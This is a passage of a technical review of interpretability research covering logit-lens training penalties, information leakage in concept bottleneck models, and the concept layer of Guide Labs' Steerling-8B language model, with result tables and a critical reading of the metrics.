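R₉₀ turns each pair of neighbouring coordinates by 90°, and Q is a random rotation that spreads this turn over all 768 coordinates. Both stay fixed during training. Every vector h is at a right angle to its rotated version (h · (R h) = 0), so a state that points exactly at the answer after the rotation was at 90° to it before. With the two-phase penalty still in place, seven of eight seeds were now usable. In a simpler version without Q, all nine seeds were usable.

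| Training | Usable seeds | LAMBADA | Perplexity | PR, early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Angle penalty, 0° at every layer | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
| Two phases, penalty alone | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4 to 22 |
| Two phases, rotation with Q | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
| Two phases, rotation without Q | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

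Oskin attributes the failures to having to find a stable set of directions for the early work while also keeping the states there under pressure. The rotation supplies the directions. The table also shows that a higher PR did not bring better quality, which is another reason not to treat the fall to 14 as a loss of capability.

The samples are small. If the rotation without Q were no more reliable than ordinary training, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable as nine of nine against five of nine about 4% of the time. The failures under the two-phase penalty may also be specific to this type of network. All eight seeds were usable in the follow-up, where Oskin applied the same penalty, without a rotation, to a model whose units compute approximate versions of "A and B" and "A but not B" from signals between 0 and 1.

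A two-phase model is deliberately designed so that the logit lens can't read its first half, but Oskin found that the directions the model uses there can be chosen. He picked 768 perpendicular directions at random and penalised correlations between the states' coordinates along them. Seven of eight seeds trained successfully and adopted the chosen directions, with a LAMBADA score of 0.265 and an increase in perplexity of 0.4. Researchers might therefore be able to assign directions in advance and read the early layers along them, without forcing those layers into the model's vocabulary. The experiment did not demonstrate such a readout, because the random directions had no meanings attached.

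A simpler penalty, based on the share of the total that lies in correlations, would have let the model score well by making a single direction much larger than the rest. Oskin prevented this by rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before measuring the correlations.

### Independent evidence

All these results come from one author, one model size and one body of text. No outside group appears to have published a replication or a direct reply by early December 2026. The follow-up isn't a replication either, since its ordinary models have the same range of perplexities as the earlier ones and are probably the same runs.

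Four of Oskin's nine ordinary training runs failed, which is a particular concern. He cites earlier work in which about one run in ten diverged early in training, with the same model size and text. Four in nine is high even though the earlier researchers called their figure a lower bound. Oskin deliberately left out the usual stabilising techniques and did not repair failed runs, because the failure rate was one of the things he wanted to measure. With a more stable recipe, more of the penalised models might train successfully, and those that did might look different on average.

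Oskin's earlier experiment in *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) tied each attention head's contribution to the residual stream to the vocabulary, so that it would decode to words. The heads collapsed to a constant output that matched overall word frequencies regardless of context. It worked better to limit each value to between 0 and 1 and leave what the head wrote unconstrained. Between 44% and 62% of the value channels then responded selectively to particular contexts, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. The collapse is another sign that attention works poorly when its output must decode to words, but it happened because a constant output was an easy way to lower the loss, not because of blurring.

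In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) also find that hidden states resemble the current token until deep in the network, then switch to the next one. They interpret this late arrival of the answer in the opposite way, as a misalignment, because the residual stream keeps carrying the current token forward while the loss concerns the next. Weakening the residual path, either at a fixed layer or through a learned gate, improved results on several benchmarks. This suggests that ordinary training may not find the best point at which to switch. It is consistent with the damage done by the KL penalty, since a weaker residual path does not force every layer to decode to the answer.

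## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

A network trained with a loss on a readable layer can still compute its answer without using what is readable there. A concept bottleneck model is designed to prevent this. One of its layers holds a score for each named concept in a list, and the later layers receive only those scores.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on X-rays and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour. A first network, the concept encoder g, turns a photograph x into a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute, perhaps 0.9 for "red wings" and 0.2 for "hooked bill". A second network, the label predictor f, turns the scores into a species:

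scores = g(x)

species = f(scores)

An expert who sees that the bill is hooked can change 0.2 to 1 and run f again. Koh and colleagues found that the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network and that such corrections raised its accuracy significantly. A correction is an intervention on a hidden state, so it also tests whether the label predictor uses the concept in the way its name suggests. Most research on the design concerns image classifiers, but developers have since built a concept layer into a language model.

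### Three ways to train the two networks

The encoder has a concept loss, which compares each score with the attribute's label, and the label predictor has a label loss. In independent training, the two networks learn separately, and f learns from the true attributes. As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes, f then sees only true values in training but receives estimated probabilities afterwards. In sequential training, g learns first and f learns from its finished scores. Joint training minimises a sum:

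joint loss = label loss + λ · sum of the concept losses

With λ = 0 this is an ordinary network, and Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the limit of a very large λ.

In joint training, the gradient of the label loss reaches the encoder, which can learn to put extra information about the species into the scores. In sequential training, the gradient doesn't reach the encoder, so the encoder isn't trained to add this information, but f can still learn to use any that the scores contain. In independent training, f is not trained on the scores, so it cannot learn to read anything hidden in them.

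### How a score carries more than its name

Suppose that species A and B are equally common, both have red wings, and no attribute on the list tells them apart. A yes-or-no value for "red wings" is "yes" for both, but a score can be 0.83 for every A and 0.87 for every B. A label predictor with a threshold of 0.85 can then classify every bird correctly.

This code barely increases the concept loss. The loss is 0.269 bits at 0.83 and 0.201 bits at 0.87, an average of 0.2349, compared with 0.2345 if both species scored 0.85. The code therefore adds about 0.0004 bits of concept loss and reduces label loss by up to one bit. Even with λ = 100, the weighted increase in concept loss would be only 0.04 bits.

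Now an expert confirms that a bird of species A has red wings and sets its score to 1. Since 1 is above 0.85, the model changes its answer to B, which is wrong even though the expert's correction was accurate.

Researchers call the extra content leakage and define it through mutual information. I(P; Q) is the number of bits by which learning P reduces uncertainty about Q. Write Cᵢ for a true attribute, Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it, and Y for the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two types, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes as

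task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Between species A and B, the true wing colour gives 0 bits about the species but the wing score gives 1 bit, which is task leakage. If B also had a hooked bill and A did not, the wing score would also give information about the bill, which is inter-concept leakage. A variant of the inter-concept measure compares two predicted concepts.

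### Early demonstrations

In 2021 two groups showed that trained models behave this way. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions and that the obvious remedies do not fully work. For example, even after the concept variables were made uncorrelated, they could each still encode several concepts.

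*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) isolated information leakage by using artificial data in which the concepts were designed to carry no information about the label. A model with soft scores still classified with high accuracy. With hard concepts, which round each score to yes or no, accuracy fell to near 0.5, the level of guessing.

Rounding the encoder's predictions removes its uncertainty along with the leaked information. The same paper recovers some of that uncertainty by making repeated, randomly varied predictions, rounding each one, and averaging the results. Averaging the predictions without rounding them reintroduced the leaked information.

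Hard concepts can also leak, and Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. A wrong yes-or-no answer can carry information about the label. For example, if joint training led the encoder to answer "no" to "red wings" for every bird of species A, that answer would separate the species but misreport the wing color. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* calls hard models free of leakage by definition, but it assumes an encoder trained independently of the label.

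The second group looked at which parts of the input the encoder uses to predict concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities*, a follow-up, altered irrelevant parts of the input and found that many concept predictors changed their scores. A score for "hooked bill" can therefore be accurate even if it does not depend on the bill.

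When two concepts are correlated, a model may learn one and use it to predict the other, according to *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023). The usual version of the CUB bird dataset is an extreme case, because all photographs of a species share the same attribute labels. An encoder that recognised the species could predict every attribute without detecting each one in the photograph.

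### Predicting a concept and holding nothing else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each variable zⱼ to predict its concept cⱼ but doesn't penalize zⱼ for encoding other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the whole input image and still satisfy the loss.

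Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for anything in zⱼ that the concept alone does not explain:

penalty = γ · sum over concepts of KL(zⱼ given the photograph ‖ zⱼ given the concept)

In this model zⱼ is an unbounded number. The encoder outputs a mean m, and the program adds random noise with a variance of 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the target distribution has the same variance and a mean of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The KL divergence for a present concept is then about 0.72 · (m − 3)² bits.

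To separate A from B, the encoder could output 2 for one and 4 for the other. This adds a penalty of 0.72 bits, multiplied by γ. Because of the noise, the output reveals only about 0.49 bits about the species. The ordinary bottleneck's code revealed a full bit for a penalty of 0.0004. In general, the average KL divergence is never smaller than the amount of information leaked.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage using a task-relevant property that is not among the listed concepts. Leakage is the share of uncertainty about that property that the layer removes, beyond what the true concepts already remove. The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets contain artificial images of simple objects, and the task is to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. The AwA2 dataset contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

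| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, minimal model with high γ | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal model with high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
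| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the artificial images, the bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy clearly depended on information from outside its concepts, since accuracy collapsed when the penalty removed the leakage. On Shapes3D, the standard bottleneck even retained information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, while the minimal model removed it. The penalty is much less effective on photographs. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points and removed only a small part of the leakage. The paper acknowledges that complete removal is difficult on such varied images.

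Corrections also became more reliable. In the standard bottleneck, correcting many concepts could increase the error. The minimal models with low and medium γ generally improved the most when concepts were corrected, except on AwA2, where leakage was low and all the methods performed about equally.

### Hard concepts, embeddings and side channels

Several designs deliberately pass more information to the label predictor. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. A hybrid model keeps the scores and adds a side channel, which gives the label predictor a set of unnamed numbers often called the residual.

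The benefit depends on how complete the concept list is. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on full and shortened lists. The paper's own model has a side channel of 20 numbers.

| Model | CUB, 112 attributes | CUB, 22 attributes | AwA2, 85 attributes | AwA2, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
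| Linear classifier given the true attributes | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Side channel (Marcou and colleagues) | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

Hard concepts barely reduce accuracy when the concept list is complete, but with a short list they reduce it by 17 points on the birds and about 24 on the animals compared with the CEM.

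These figures also show that one measure of leakage misses leaked information that only makes up for badly detected attributes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. If we take the linear classifier's accuracy as that best accuracy, the CEM leaks 15.7 points on the short animal list. By this measure it leaks nothing on the short bird list, where its accuracy is 64.8% and the classifier's is 84.9%, even though it is far more accurate there than the hard model.

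### How a bypass can score near zero on leakage

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which they know the rule that links concepts to labels. A model must sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. In one version, the training robots have only six of ten foot types, and the concept list names only those six, so 40% of the test robots have feet that are not on the list.

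They compared a standard bottleneck with a CEM, a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) that treats each concept as a random variable, and an energy-based model (ECBM) that trains concept detection and label prediction together. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the program rounded each model's own concept scores to yes or no and fed them back as though an expert had supplied them. This changes no concept's yes-or-no value, so any change in accuracy on the affected robots means the model was using something other than those values.

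| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with all concepts corrected | Task leakage | Change when given its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 77.6% | 85.7% | 0.052 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 85.8% | 87.6% | 0.098 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 86.1% | 0.108 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 84.3% | 0.002 | −6.0 points |

The leakage figures come from one training run and the accuracies from ten. The models rank in the same order on inter-concept leakage, from 0.041 for ProbCBM to 0.000 for ECBM.

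ECBM looks the purest by these measures because its label prediction doesn't pass through its concept scores, so the scores carry no hidden information about the label. Until someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image. The leakage formula covers the concept variables but not the route to the output, so it can't detect this bypass. As in the parallel-copy network, the clean readout is separate from the computation that produces the output.

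ECBM's accuracy changes when it is given its own answers because this switches it from the image route to the concept route. The effect was far larger with concepts chosen by a language model: accuracy fell by 42.3 points when ECBM was given its own answers and by 42.9 when it was given the true ones.

By contrast, the standard bottleneck's scores contain some extra information about the label, but rounding them did no harm. Its label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values and apparently never used the extra information. The CEM's vectors also held information about foot shape that its label predictor mostly ignored. A probe fitted to robots with unlisted feet could tell pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy, but a probe fitted to the training robots managed only 30% to 90%, so the vectors encoded the shape in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could not read reliably.

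None of the four models beat an ordinary network's 88% on this list, even with every concept corrected. With the seven concepts the rule uses, the corrected standard bottleneck reached 92.0%.

Leakage did the most damage when software supplied the concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one bottleneck model on human concept labels for 25 bird species and another on labels from the image-text model CLIP. The CLIP-labeled model looked about twice as accurate at first, but correcting every concept lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the human-labeled model's from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird figures come from a single run, but corrections also helped only the human-labeled model on photographs of skin lesions, where results were averaged over several runs.

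### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field has been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. A concept list is complete only if the photograph says nothing more about the species once the attributes are known:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here X is the photograph, C is the full set of true attributes, and the bar means "given". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this condition to define when a user can explain a prediction from the concepts alone. Real concept lists rarely meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't reach the best accuracy possible from the photograph.

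Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, the other representations) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other concepts)

Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the relevant information missing from the concept list. Localization means that everything a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes. Using the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 to encode extra information fails because the same number also holds the concept, so correcting the concept destroys the extra information.

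To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label loss when every concept has its true value:

L_int = label loss of f(true concepts, residual)

This method trains the model on the same intervention that experts will later perform. Formally, it targets only sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization should follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and it is simpler to read a concept from the place where the correction puts it than to encode it again elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. An ordinary bird classifier was trained with no concept loss while 22 of its neurons were overwritten with true attributes. The network learned to use the attributes in those neurons, and the neurons came to predict them with an AUC of 80.8%. (The AUC is the chance that a bird with the attribute scores higher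 than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.)

The main evidence comes from a hybrid model with 22 attributes and 500 unnamed numbers. With a strong L_int, it identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and its concept scores were almost as good (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). It also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the label predictor. On average, the hybrid and the independent bottleneck shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two runs of the independent bottleneck. When the hybrid was trained without L_int, the overlap was 2.01.

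This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses the named attributes much as the leak-free model does, but it does not show that they account for most of each prediction. Five hundred inputs with small weights can together outweigh five with large ones, and the gain of almost 26 points must come largely from information outside the named attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model using the same attributes explains no more and is far less accurate. This is persuasive for an expert who wants a good diagnosis with some reasons attached, but less so for an overseer who fears that the deciding factor is not among the named attributes.

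### Corrections that make the prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, (2026) accept that leakage can be benign but prove that the two conditions, localization and sufficiency, do not guarantee it. They construct cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

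Correcting a concept score to its true value can lower accuracy. Suppose two equally common species differ only in whether they have red wings. The encoder gets this attribute wrong whenever the wing is in shadow, and only then, which is a tenth of photographs. The residual contains a flag for shadow. The label predictor can learn to use the score as it is when the flag is off and reverse it when the flag is on, which makes every prediction correct. If an expert corrects the scores for the shadowed wings, the flag stays on, the label predictor reverses the corrected scores, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If shadow is equally common in both species, this model satisfies sufficiency and localization exactly.

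L_int would penalise that behaviour, but only by checking the state in which every concept is correct. An expert with a hundred attributes to inspect will correct a few and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for single steps:

L_mono = average of max(0, label loss after one more correction − label loss before it)

The program randomly samples sets of earlier corrections and a next correction. It blocks the gradient to the concept scores so that the model can't lower this loss by distorting those scores.

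Hybrid models were tested on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, with the attributes corrected in 512 random orders. Harm is the rise in average label loss compared with making no corrections, so negative values are improvements.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Worst harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
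| With L_int and L_mono | not given | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without either loss, correcting every concept raised the label loss by 0.0198. Harm was also greater when the concept list left more of the task unexplained. L_mono made the remaining harm very small, though about half of the correction orders still passed through a state worse than no correction. These results are averages over many photographs, so a correction that helps on average may still worsen the prediction for a particular bird.

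### Letting a correction reach the residual

In the shadow example, the damage occurs because the correction changes the concept and leaves the flag as it was. The model of Marcou and colleagues updates both. For each photograph it predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept variables and the residual variables, including how they vary together. When an expert fixes a concept, the model recalculates the rest. With one concept and one residual variable, the rule is

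new residual mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of the concept) · (corrected value − predicted value)

Suppose the model predicted −1 for "red wings" and the correction sets it to 2. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the residual mean rises by 1.5. In the same way, a correction could lower a shadow flag that had accompanied the mistake.

On the list of 22 bird attributes, accuracy rose from 68.2% to above 90% once all the concepts were correct. A linear classifier gets only 84.9% from the true attributes, so the model combined the corrections with information from its residual. When the residual had 500 numbers, corrections barely changed the accuracy unless training included the loss L_int, which made the model respond almost as strongly as it did with a residual of 20 numbers. This comparison varies the loss and the size of the residual, so it does not show how much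 the propagation rule contributes. Marcou and colleagues note that the rule has little effect if the model learns only weak covariances within each photograph. They suggest that the covariances might also help to reveal what the residual numbers represent, which nobody has yet worked out.

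## Pretraining a language model with a concept layer

A concept layer for a language model needs many more concepts than one for birds, and even a very long list will miss some of what people write about. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, therefore combines 33,732 named concepts with a large side channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model from scratch with this layer in place.

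Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in step by step, using the earlier blocks and the tokens already filled in. During training, the model predicts randomly masked tokens.

### Labelling the training text

People could not label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic labeling system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, called chunks, and had a language model describe each with about 10 to 15 free-form tags. A chunk about catching rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming" and "informational-guide". The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and had the language model name the rest. They then merged near-duplicates and added short lists for tone, demographic references and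 alignment-related topics, which gave the final 33,732 concepts.

A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion chunks. A label indicates that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, but not at which token, and a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent.

The labels are rough, with an average score of 2.94 from a language-model judge on new chunks, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The evidence for the names is stronger. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and noise in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit to the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and at most 2.72 for the names of related but wrong concepts. This study tests whether the names fit the training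 text, not what the model's concept variables encode.

### Splitting the last hidden state

The concept layer sits between the last of the 32 transformer layers and the unembedding. Two small networks take the hidden state h as input. One gives each known concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1, and the other gives a score uⱼ to each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which are learned during training without labels. Some of the unknown concepts are recognisable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for broken Unicode characters and another for British spelling.

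Each concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ for a known concept and Vⱼ for an unknown one. The layer adds these vectors up, weighted by their scores, and puts whatever is left of h into a residual ε:

k̂ = sum of kᵢ·Kᵢ

û = sum of uⱼ·Vⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown ones enter the sums. The unembedding receives h̄. Because it is linear, the score (or logit) of any token y splits in the same way, where U_y is the row of the unembedding for y:

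score(y) = U_y·k̂ + U_y·û + U_y·ε

Suppose the model is filling in the word after "Miles Davis plays the". With invented numbers, the score for "trumpet" might break down like this:

| Part | Concept score | Vector's effect on "trumpet" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: jazz | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known: brass instruments | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts together | | | 3.5 |
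| Residual | | | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 10.0 |

If someone sets the jazz score to 0 and holds everything else fixed, the total falls by exactly 2.7, to 7.3.

### The training loss

The objective has four terms:

total loss = L_LM + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_ind

Madsen and colleagues set all three weights to 1. L_LM is the cross-entropy of the predictions for the masked tokens, computed from h̄.

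L_concept compares the known scores with the labels. Since the labels apply to whole chunks, the program first computes the probability that a concept occurs at one or more of the chunk's masked tokens:

chunk probability = 1 − product over masked tokens of (1 − k)

If the scores at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, this probability is 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6. L_concept is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels, averaged over concepts and chunks.

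L_rec trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out. Write k̂_true for the value k̂ would have if every known score matched its label:

L_rec = average over masked tokens of |û − (h − k̂_true)|²

L_ind discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information:

L_ind = sum over coordinates a and b of S_ab² / (d²·(M − 1))

Here S_ab is the sum, over the M masked tokens, of coordinate a of k̂ times coordinate b of û, with each coordinate's average subtracted before multiplying, and d is the length of the vectors. The last two terms update only the network for the unknown concepts.

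To limit leakage into the known scores, the program sometimes replaced k̂ with k̂_true. It did so at every step early in pretraining, then at half the steps, and at none by the end of mid-training, a further stage on 150 billion tokens. In a smaller model, dropping the replacement entirely during pretraining left the capability measures unchanged, but the match between concept vectors and their names stalled near 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.7 with the replacement.

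The program also applies dropout to the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions for a given kind of explanation. The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning.

| Condition | Requirement | Status in Steerling-8B |
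|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Architecture, though the residual weakens it |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit to within a tolerance ξ | Exact for edits to the final sum, a matter for measurement elsewhere |
| Validity | Training covered the states that the edits produce | Built in for masked input tokens, a matter for testing with concept edits |
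| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | A matter for measurement |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The layer always reports the rest, but the share needs measuring |

Masking trains the model to represent a missing input token, so researchers can explain its output by comparing the results with and without a word. But Madsen and colleagues found that concept edits were not valid at first, because adding a concept's vector to the hidden states after pretraining produced states that had not occurred in training. They had to train the model to respond to these edits.

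### What the layer costs

To measure how the concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. At each of four compute budgets, they tried four to six model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted this loss as proportional to C^α, where C is compute. In a separate fit, they estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

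| Family | α | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

They describe the difference as a small, fixed offset and conclude that it doesn't grow with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) likewise called interpretability a "fixed tax" in an earlier report from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Taken literally, however, the new fits imply that models with the layer improve faster and eventually overtake those without it. This is probably because the concept list makes up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The small models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. Madsen and colleagues give this explanation for the exponents.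 The floors are also very uncertain, and the 90% interval for diffusion with concepts runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

The compute budgets in the paper's appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Models with and without the concept layer overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, so the direct evidence for a constant penalty from the layer covers roughly a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations but has no counterpart without the layer. The fitted curve predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, compared with a measured 2.72), so models with the layer scale predictably.

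The benchmark comparison is larger in scale but less controlled. On seven tests, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, while six open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute average 57.8%. These averages are the basis for the claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers.

| Base model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
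| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The second column shows how much the choice of training text matters. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where its score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after mid-training on a mixture with more mathematics. The comparison doesn't control for data, diffusion versus next-token training, or how each developer ran the tests. Some of the shortfall may also be unrelated to concepts, because an overly aggressive masking schedule lowered the model's knowledge scores late in pretraining. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when the model scored 33.6% on six tests, against an average of 45.4% for five peers.

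### Do the metrics show interpretability?

Madsen and colleagues report that four interpretability measures improved with compute in both families with the concept layer. For Steerling-8B itself, the values were:

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
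| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concept vectors and names, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is very small because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. Chunks in the labelling system's validation set had about eight labels each. At that rate, a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability would already have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

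The dependence between the two parts is harder to predict than the general trend suggests. For Steerling-8B, a fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and a fit based on parameters and tokens predicted 0.62. The measured value was 1.55 after mid-training, and instruction tuning nearly doubled it. The measure detects only linear dependence.

Concept contribution is the paper's measure of coverage:

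share = (|U_y·k̂| + |U_y·û|) / (|U_y·k̂| + |U_y·û| + |U_y·ε|)

In the "trumpet" example this is 8.5/10, or 85%. It would also be 85% if the known concepts contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 8. Changing only the unknown concepts' contribution in the original example to −3.5 would also give 85%, even though the total score would then be 3 and half of it would come from the residual.

The measure therefore doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute. The unknown part is likely to be large, because L_rec trains it to reproduce everything in h that the labels miss, and it can use four times as many concepts at once as the named part. An overseer may be able to name some of the unknown concepts afterwards, but training doesn't tie them to any meaning.

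### An exact sum that leaves the output alone

Substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

An appendix to the paper states that when the residual is present and nobody edits a concept, the unembedding receives the same vector as it would without the concept layer. Replacing every concept score with a random number would leave the output unchanged and the decomposition exact, because the residual would absorb the difference. Setting the jazz score to 0 lowers the score for "trumpet" only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recomputed the residual, the residual would rise by 2.7 and the total would stay at 10.

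Exactness is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and nativeness holds only in a weak sense. Unlike an ordinary concept bottleneck, Steerling-8B lets information bypass its concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that designs with such side channels give up some fidelity to gain capability.

Guide Labs' own experiments show this trade-off. The design of Ismail and colleagues had no residual, so h could affect the output only through known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared designs with and without the residual in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leaving it out raised the loss throughout training and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation, from about 36% to 31%. Concept contribution rose to 100%, but only because there was no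 residual to contribute.

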